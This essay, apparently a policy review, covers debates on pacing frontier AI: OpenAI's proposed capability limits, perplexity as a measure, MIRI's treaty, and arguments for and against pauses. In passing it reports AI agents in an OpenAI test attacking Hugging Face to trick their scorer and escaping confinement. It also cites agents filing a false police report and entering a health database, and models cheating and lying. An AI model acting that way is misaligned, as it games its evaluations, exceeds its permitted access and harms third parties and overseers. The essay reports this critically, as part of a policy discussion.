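Revell (2026), in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, reports that Altman particularly fears losing control of AI and concentrating too much power. Competition among developers helps prevent the concentration of power, but it makes loss of control harder to prevent because more companies have to agree on any limit.

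OpenAI's statement proposes shared standards that would set "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve or as people become more capable. Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and think every frontier developer should make the same commitment.

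#### Why alignment might not be enough

OpenAI warns in its statement that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This concern goes beyond most proposals for safe AI, which treat alignment as the main goal.

Suppose a government asks a perfectly aligned superintelligence to redesign its tax system, and the AI produces a plan whose effects no economist can follow. Ministers can still reject the plan, but they can't judge it, and if every earlier plan worked, they will probably stop trying. People are then no longer really making the decisions, even though they haven't lost control in the usual sense of an AI acting against their intentions.

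If this is right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify building AI of unlimited ability. Developers would still need a limit relative to human ability, which would be hard to define because people who use AI can do far more than people without it. If what people can do with AI counts as human ability, each better model raises the limit for the next one, so the limit may never stop any developer.

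#### What the proposal leaves open

The statement gives no figure for the first limit and no timetable. Constantin adds that it does not specify who would check that developers follow the rules, or what would happen to those that don't. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

That is too harsh, since a limit can be real even if people may later change it, as they do with speed limits. But drivers have to know the current limit, and someone has to be able to check their speed. Without a number and an enforcer, nobody can tell whether a developer has broken OpenAI's rule.

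OpenAI is more specific about the safeguards. Developers would pass the first threshold only if they could still monitor their models reliably. Commenting on Pachocki's September essay, Mowshowitz called Astra's lack of monitorability alarming. If he is right, a strict version of the first threshold might already apply to OpenAI.

Faisal points out that Altman and Brockman do not mention government, whereas Amodei published detailed proposals for legislation on the same day. OpenAI has not generally opposed a role for governments, though. In June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. In September, Altman urged the UN Security Council to support shared standards and welcomed a federal safety framework. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* then outlined common measurements and rules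 for reporting incidents, and argued that the United States should lead. Any of these plans could provide an enforcer, but the November statement does not specify one.

### How perplexity works

OpenAI suggests measuring AI progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of development, a model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Each time, it gives a probability to every possible token. The score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

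Suppose two models are reading a sentence that begins "She locked" and continues "the front door".

| Actual next word | Probability from model A | Probability from model B |
|---|---|---|
| the | 50% | 62.5% |
| front | 12.5% | 25% |
| door | 25% | 80% |
| All three, multiplied | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. With three words, this is the cube root of 64, or 4, for model A and the cube root of 8, or 2, for model B. On average, model A's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words, and model B's are as uncertain as a choice between two. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report its natural logarithm instead, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for model A and 0.69 for model B.

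Good prediction also makes text easier to compress. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit to store, and a word with a probability of one eighth takes three. Storing the three words above would in principle take six bits with model A and three with model B.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from training it to compress, or equivalently to predict, a vast amount of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. This is plausible, because predicting the next line of a computer program well often requires working out what the program does. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though they show competitors where the company stands.

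Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, which some existing rules use to decide which models they cover. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power, a limit on computing power doesn't account for the improvement, but a limit on perplexity does. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point, and Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural measure to base limits on.

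Deciding where to set a limit is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score. Regulators could look up the score at which earlier models learned to write working software, but they could not tell from a chart which abilities the next improvement would bring.

Outsiders also cannot easily check the scores, so they have to trust OpenAI's results. The company measures perplexity on its own internal code, which it keeps secret and out of training. This makes the test fairer because models cannot memorise the code.

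### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

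Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because developers continue training after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that score well. This can teach it to reason through a problem at length before it answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Kaplan's reply, lists the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

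| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so a regulator who looked only at loss would worry about it most, even though o1 and o3 are more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

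Mowshowitz observes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If governments had capped perplexity near GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that governments were basing their rules on larger pretraining runs while companies were turning to other methods.

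Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model or format the test. Under a limit on perplexity, companies would want a strong model to look weaker. For example, a developer could leave some kinds of code out of pretraining and teach them after the official test, so that the model predicts code badly during the test but writes it well for customers. Even honest companies' scores would not be directly comparable, because each company uses its own code for the test. Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only how quickly the scores improve.

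Finally, a cap on pretraining would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). His concern is reasonable because reinforcement learning rewards whatever behavior scores well, which can include tricking the scorer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to trick their scorer.

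#### How much a cap would slow progress

A cap on perplexity could still slow AI down. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models whose weights anyone can download and compared reasoning models whose pretraining was equally good. Capabilities rose 52% as fast among these models as among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). At that rate, if capabilities normally rose ten points a year on some scale, they would still rise about five under a cap.

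Ivanov treats this as the most a cap could slow progress, and is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more money into everything else, so the real slowdown might be smaller. A slowdown of one third would give safety researchers some extra time, but even that would not keep AI below a fixed level of ability, which is what OpenAI wants the limits to do.

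Kaplan's first objection is weaker against OpenAI's proposal than against a cap on perplexity alone. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from reasoning and is hard to compare across companies, and OpenAI wants to use it alongside other evaluations. Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two companies therefore mostly agree that a limit should rest on several measures, but they still have to settle which measure prevails when two conflict, as they would for GPT-4.5 and o3.

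### Where other developers stand

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country also paused, and he said he thought so. On a panel with Amodei at the same meeting, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. These statements are weaker than a conditional commitment (a promise to slow or stop only if others do the same) because he promised nothing on Google's behalf. When OpenAI published its perplexity scores, Mowshowitz called on Google to publish its own, which would be a fairly easy way to support shared limits.

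#### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has concentrated on how its models should behave. It set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks*. In an essay on interest.co.nz, Suleyman described this as AI that remains controllable and subordinate to humanity. He favours superintelligence in particular fields over a single system that can improve itself endlessly. A medical system, for example, could diagnose better than any doctor but be unable to run a company or design its own successor.

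In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if the only way to complete it is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

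If the agents in OpenAI's July test had followed such a code, they would have failed their impossible tasks and left Hugging Face alone. But OpenAI had also tried to teach its models to respect boundaries, and the training only partly worked. Microsoft's code would protect people only if the company could reliably train models to follow it. OpenAI's proposed limit does not depend on successful training in the same way, because it restricts a model's capabilities in case its training has failed.

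#### Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Other developers have shown less interest in shared limits. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out a plan to give everyone their own superintelligence. He acknowledged new safety concerns and the need to be careful about which models to make freely available, but proposed no limit on what Meta would build. Some Meta employees signed the statement on pacing in July 2026, but not on the company's behalf.

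Musk has supported slowing down more than once, but his company xAI is still trying to catch up with the leaders. Axios, as quoted in Mowshowitz's post, reports that he expects people to become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligence. He has also backed technology that would connect human brains to computers and help people keep an advantage. Under OpenAI's first principle, the limit on AI depends on what people can do, so this technology could justify a higher limit.

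The European Union's code of practice gives some idea of which developers will accept common rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Chinese companies have made some safety promises elsewhere. Zhipu signed the 2024 Seoul summit commitments, promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below limits it set itself. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on matters such as testing and transparency. These promises show that Chinese developers will accept some common practices, but not that they support a shared limit on capability.

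### How this case differs from Anthropic's

OpenAI's case for shared limits holds even if OpenAI is no better than its competitors, while Anthropic's case for building depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would take its place. If every developer had to meet the same standard and someone checked that they did, it would matter much less which company was ahead. OpenAI would also have less reason to believe the worst about its competitors, a bias Zarkesh noticed at Anthropic.

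Amodei and Pachocki differ mainly in emphasis. Amodei also wants binding rules for the whole industry, and Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI would hold back from further scaling on its own if necessary. But Pachocki does not think one company's restraint is enough, and wants international coordination to enforce formal safety standards.

Shared limits do not exist yet, so OpenAI needs another reason to continue. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment is a hard research problem and that people need AI's help to make fast progress on it. OpenAI therefore wants to build an automated AI researcher, and thinks AI may do a significant share of the company's research by March 2028. Such a system could find mistakes and test ideas much faster than people can. It could also make models more capable before anyone has agreed on a limit.

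A defender could reply that AI may become useful for safety research well before it becomes too dangerous to control. If so, developers should build up to the useful level and stop short of the dangerous one. But this works only if they know roughly where both levels are, and OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. Each developer also gains by breaking a limit that its rivals obey, so even a well-chosen limit would need to be enforced.

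## The case for stopping now and the case against slowing down

Anthropic and OpenAI both want to keep building AI, but more cautiously. Some critics think nobody should build more capable AI until researchers know how to control it. Others think the danger is too small, or the benefits too large, to justify slowing down.

### Why MIRI wants AI development to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has studied how to align superintelligence for about two decades and thinks nobody is close to achieving it. *Summary* (2026), a short guide to a treaty MIRI has drafted, predicts that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. MIRI also expects little time to prepare, and wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that it would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades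 away.

MIRI's argument starts from a point Pachocki also makes, that developers grow AI more than they design it. Nobody can find a goal in a model's weights and replace it with a better one, so developers can't be sure which goal their training produced.

MIRI's governance researchers set out the full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They point out that developers have not solved today's much easier problems. Users can still get around models' safeguards, and models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Much harder problems will probably appear only once AI is capable enough to take power from people permanently. Engineers usually learn from accidents, but if AI took power permanently, nobody would be in a position to apply the lesson.

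The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that training methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence for the forecast that the first failure of a far more capable system would be fatal. Scher and colleagues admit that they do not fully defend their view of alignment, but their case for a treaty requires much less, because they think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Their reason is that governments already impose strict rules on dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. By the standards of nuclear regulators, they are plainly right. Someone can therefore reject MIRI's prediction of near-certain disaster and still support its treaty.

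Scher and colleagues also doubt OpenAI's plan to have AI do much of the alignment research. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. They accept that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today, but consider it an irresponsible gamble.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building superintelligence. They would form its first executive council, and each could collect its own evidence that the other was complying. People could keep using existing AI.

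MIRI's main limit would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² anyone could train freely. California's transparency law only starts to apply at 10²⁶, a hundred times MIRI's limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so nobody could legally train it again.

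To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Outside monitored facilities, nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips.

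The coalition would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but propose it because better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then reach it without permission. A single discovery can also save years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required computing power about sevenfold.

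If a country refused to join or broke the rules, the coalition would start with export controls and sanctions, and could then disrupt the country's AI projects by other means. The most dangerous question in the plan is how far the coalition would go, especially against a country with nuclear weapons.

The restrictions might last for decades. Scher and colleagues leave the details of lifting them open, but suggest these conditions:

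- Alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that there are methods that work for superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems.
- A cautious project under global monitoring is ready to do the building.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement the world would give up some useful AI and the United States would lose its lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that governments would gain powers they could abuse. They also accept that neither the United States nor China was willing to sign in 2025, and propose building up to the full agreement in stages.

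Delay makes the plan harder to carry out. The draft treaty mainly controls training. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments will have to control its use as well. OpenAI has since classed its Astra model as "Critical" for cyberattacks. A treaty signed now might therefore have to restrict some models that companies already sell.

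### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

A treaty could take years to negotiate, and the AI Futures Project wants a pause before the talks begin. Lifland sets out its preferred order:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. MIRI's agreement is one of the deals the group has in mind.
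3. Resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Development should then go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States also tries to slow China down.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks the slowdown needed to make the risk very small would last far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States probably cannot manage it alone.

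By pausing first, the United States would give up part of its lead before China had promised anything in return. But China has little reason to trust a country that proposes a halt while building at full speed. It would also be hard to tell when the talks had failed, and the companies waiting to resume would have a strong interest in how that was decided. The third step still makes this plan less absolute than MIRI's, since it accepts that the United States might have to build dangerous AI slowly.

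### Grace on too little and too much regulation

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about extinction, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. Grace thinks badly designed rules do little to change this, because their most common effect is to slow development by accident.

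Suppose an overly strict rule delays useful AI by two years. People lose its benefits for that time but can then repeal the rule. If a rule is too weak and AI escapes human control, people may not get another chance to strengthen it.

This is a good argument against insisting on perfect rules before having any. It is less convincing as a defence of every slowdown, because bad rules can also concentrate power, as Carlsmith warns, or cause a political backlash that makes the next rule harder to pass.

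### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits list five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence.

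Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. The nonprofits say of such warnings, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They also cite recent cases of AI agents acting on their own, including one that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another that got into an Australian government health database.

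The warnings make it hard for the companies to argue in court that the danger is imaginary. But a company can warn that a technology could be catastrophic without admitting that it broke the law, and no American statute specifically forbids building superintelligence. The nonprofits will have to tie its development to an existing legal duty or persuade the judge that developing it is unfair. California also requires private plaintiffs under this law to show that they have lost money or property. As of mid-November, no court had ruled and no company had filed a response. Even a complete victory would bind only the companies in the case, so developers elsewhere could continue.

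### The costs of delay

People who oppose slowing down first point to what AI could do in the meantime. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. President Trump also favours rapid development, to stay ahead of China. Swenson reports that Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves but is open to more guardrails.

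Delaying economic growth has lasting effects. Suppose AI would raise yearly growth from 3% to 5%. If the faster growth starts five years late, the economy will be about 9% smaller in every later year than it would have been. For people in poor countries, that could mean going without medicine or reliable electricity.

The loss of life from delay could be larger. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. A 0.075% chance of killing everyone alive has the same expected number of deaths. A one-year delay would therefore save lives on average only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points.

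| Share of deaths AI could prevent | A one-year delay must lower the risk by | A 20-year delay must lower it by |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.075 points | 1.5 points |
| Half | 0.375 points | 7.5 points |
| All | 0.75 points | 15 points |

On these figures, a short delay is easy to justify for anyone who takes the experts' estimates seriously, but a long halt is harder. A 20-year halt that removed a 10% risk entirely would be worthwhile if AI could prevent half of all deaths, but not if it could prevent all of them. People who expect AI to end ageing therefore have a serious reason to oppose MIRI's plan, even if they accept the 10% figure.

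The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if future generations count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of millions of years. The calculation also treats a gamble with everyone's life as acceptable if the average outcome is good enough, a standard no safety regulator uses.

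### Whether development could restart

wolajacy (2026) argues in the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause might also turn out to be permanent. wolajacy attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the slow, steady improvement of computer chips over decades, and to enormous growth in investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets.

A pause would break that momentum. Investors who expected rapid growth would take their money elsewhere, and wolajacy thinks this would probably cause an AI winter, a long period with little funding. The post gives the recent "Jensen Huang crisis" at Nvidia as an example of how easily markets panic. After that, progress would depend on Moore's law alone. A hundredfold increase in computing power takes about four years if developers triple it each year, but about thirteen if they have to wait for chips to double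 in power every two years.

wolajacy concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that now may be the best chance anyone will have. MIRI's leaders called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. wolajacy turns the title round: "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Without some way to stop ageing, that is literally true of everyone alive today.

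The argument is more persuasive about a long delay than about a permanent one. Thirteen years is a long time for someone who is ill, but it is not permanent, and Moore's law would keep making a restart cheaper. Grace considers the risk of a very long halt low, and compares the worry to refusing water while on fire for fear of never getting warm again. People will not forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters believe.

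A slowdown can be brief or last for decades. In 1974, biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met in California the following February, agreed on safety rules, and resumed work. But after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American companies began building almost no new reactors for over thirty years. The biologists' pause covered a few kinds of experiment and cost little. Reactors were expensive, the public feared them, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead. Frontier AI is also expensive, but it has no obvious substitute and already has more than a billion users.

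### Incumbents and freedom

Rules can protect the companies that are already ahead. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance suggested that when a big established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. Huang goes further and suspects AI leaders of having ulterior motives for urging a slowdown, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026). He has an interest too, because a slowdown could greatly reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

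Agreements between companies to slow down can also raise antitrust concerns. In September 2026, the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit claiming that the four companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating to slow AI, potentially harming their paying subscribers. Some of these companies also face a separate suit for refusing to stop.

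A complete halt would cost the leading companies a lot, but it could still entrench them. Under MIRI's draft, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling many of their existing models, while a new company could not train one to match them. Governments could respond by regulating prices or requiring the leaders to license their models, but the market would still be far less open than it is now.

Others object to such powers on principle. Reece (2026) quotes an essay in the technology newsletter Stratechery whose author finds a national or global regime to regulate intelligence so repellent that he would rather take his chances. He adds, "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well."

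Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is a bigger threat to freedom. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with very little public oversight. That is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it gives skeptics little reason to accept inspections and limits on research to prevent something they don't expect to happen.

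### Doubts about the forecasts of catastrophe

Huang says there is a "0% chance" of an AI doomsday. The zero refers to AI ending the world by 2030, according to *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). He considers predictions that AI could destroy humanity within a few years irresponsible and unscientific, CBS News reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*. Huang is right that nobody can calculate these risks from past records, but the lack of a record is no better evidence for 0% than for 50%.

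Huang does not think speed should mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* reports that later in September he said companies that cannot control their systems should shut down. The nonprofits are asking the court to order something close to that. They and Huang mainly disagree about whether the companies can control their AI, and in July OpenAI failed to confine its own agents.

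The economics writer Nicholas Decker takes a more moderate view in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He accepts that AI could one day kill everyone, for example by evading other AI systems that monitor it for long enough to make biological weapons. But he sees no realistic way for this to happen within the next three years, and thinks companies can lower the risk by spending more on monitoring and delaying when a situation looks dangerous. Mechanize, a company that was hiring software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. Even if he is right about the timing, three years is a short time to negotiate a treaty and track down the world's AI chips.

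#### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest argument against the forecasts in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, as electricity did. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into useful products, and people have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Hospitals and courts will be even slower to hand important decisions to AI, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators are watching.

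Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, which gives people time to correct mistakes. They also think control does not depend entirely on alignment, because companies already limit what software can reach, monitor it, and build in ways to shut it off, and they can do the same with AI. They treat a takeover by misaligned AI as a speculative risk, and argue that policies designed around it could make matters worse. Restricting AI to a few trusted organisations, for example, would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those organisations' security. They would rather make society resilient, with better cyberdefence and more support for the people who respond when something goes wrong.

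The Hugging Face incident bears on both halves of this argument. The attack came from a test inside OpenAI, so it didn't depend on hospitals or courts adopting AI. Slow adoption offers little protection against agents that break out of a developer's own computers. But Hugging Face itself detected and contained the attack, which is the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, though it may not be enough against a more capable swarm.

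Some of the dispute comes from different ideas of what "fast" means. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz observes that many opponents of slowing down imagine progress that is very fast by historical standards but far slower than what the signatories of the July statement fear. Most signatories would be happy for AI to advance at least as fast as those opponents want. If AI never begins to improve itself rapidly, the limits the signatories propose might rarely apply.

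### Reversibility and the cost of error

Each side accuses the other of risking an irreversible mistake. Supporters of a halt have the better argument about humanity as a whole, because humanity can end a pause but can't recover from extinction. For individuals, the loss from delay is just as permanent. If a pause delays an AI-discovered cure for cancer until 2036, the cure will come too late for someone who dies of the disease in 2035.

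Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause that would be easier to reverse. A company would stop work on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others did not follow. It would keep its experts and its income, which answers much of wolajacy's worry about losing momentum. Some of that worry remains because investors are paying for expected growth as well as current sales.

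Ending a global halt would be harder, so one could last for decades even if nobody intended it to be permanent. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which stops progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. To approve new models, an international body would probably have to examine secret methods that countries might refuse to share. Under MIRI's condition, researchers would also need years of success at alignment before anyone could build more capable systems, but sceptics could always say that success with weaker systems proves little about superintelligence.

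A pause could also end too suddenly. Carlsmith warns of an overhang, in which progress builds up during a pause and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it. Opponents of a pause cannot easily combine this warning with wolajacy's warning that development may never restart. A gradual restart under rules agreed in advance would reduce both risks.

Opponents of a slowdown would rather wait for better evidence, but the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks it may come too late. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. By the calculation above, a much lower chance would still justify a short delay, but it would not by itself justify a delay of decades. The case for MIRI's agreement therefore depends heavily on how long alignment takes.

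The two sides and the developers would accept quite different reasons to continue:

| View | What would justify continuing |
|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues at MIRI | A long record of success at alignment, and expert agreement that the methods work for superintelligence |
| Lifland | High confidence that the AI is safe. If talks with China fail, slow development without it |
| The nonprofits suing in California | A reliable way to control AI systems, which they say no company has |
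| Anthropic | Rivals will build AI anyway, people can make it safe, and a careful company lowers the overall risk |
| OpenAI | Sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold, under limits that all developers share |
| Huang | Companies can control their systems. Those that cannot should shut down |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI spreads slowly enough for people to adapt and correct mistakes |
| wolajacy | The risk of extinction is no more than moderate, and a pause might be permanent |

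## Whether one developer's restraint changes the outcome

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that one company stopping by itself would achieve little. In its June essay on self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that one company could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Earlier, when Anthropic revised its safety policy, Jared Kaplan said the company felt that stopping model training while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune.

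### What happens when one company stops

Suppose the leading developer would finish a certain model in March and its closest rival would match it in May. If the leader stops, the world gets a model of that capability in May instead of March. If the rival stops instead, the model still arrives in March. A company that stops alone can therefore delay the frontier by at most its own lead, unless its absence also slows the others.

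*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is a little higher. Anthropic can recover most of the lost time because its research continues during the delay.

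The indirect effects could be larger but are harder to predict. Rivals learn from the leader's published methods and products, and hurry because the leader is ahead. Without the leader, they might slow down, or they might hire its researchers, win its customers and speed up.

Anthropic has a weaker case when it says that a pause would not start a wider deliberation. Amodei only published an essay on 12 September, and the Associated Press reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded in agreement the same day. A company that gave up its lead would be much harder to ignore. However, Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. But most signatories gave up nothing by signing, and no leading developer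 has yet stopped building more capable models to see whether its rivals would do the same.

Anthropic also warns that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. The strength of this argument for continuing depends on who is in second place, and companies tend to think badly of their rivals.

### A game between two developers

Game theory can show why two developers might race even if both would prefer to be careful. Suppose A and B each choose between caution and racing. The table gives their payoffs in arbitrary units, with A's first.

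| A's choice | B's choice | Payoffs if racing is safe for the racer | Payoffs if racing also endangers the racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Careful | Races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Races | Careful | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If racing is safe for the racer, it is the better choice whatever the rival does. A developer who races gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a racing rival. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both developers race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if both were careful.

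But a developer that races can also destroy itself. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if it goes well, but has a 50% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves the developer with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 2 on average, so a developer now does best to be cautious if the other is cautious, though it still does best to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

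In a stag hunt, a developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival is careful with probability p, caution has an expected payoff of 3p and racing has one of 2p + (1 − p), so caution is better when p is above one half. A developer might therefore race if it thinks its rival is 40% likely to be careful and hold back if it thinks the chance is 60%, even if none of its other views change.

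Conditional commitments and verification therefore work well here. If each developer promises to be careful as long as the other is, and each can check, neither has to fear being the only careful one. Neither gains by cheating, since cheating yields 2 and caution yields 3, so verification only has to reassure each developer that the other is being careful.

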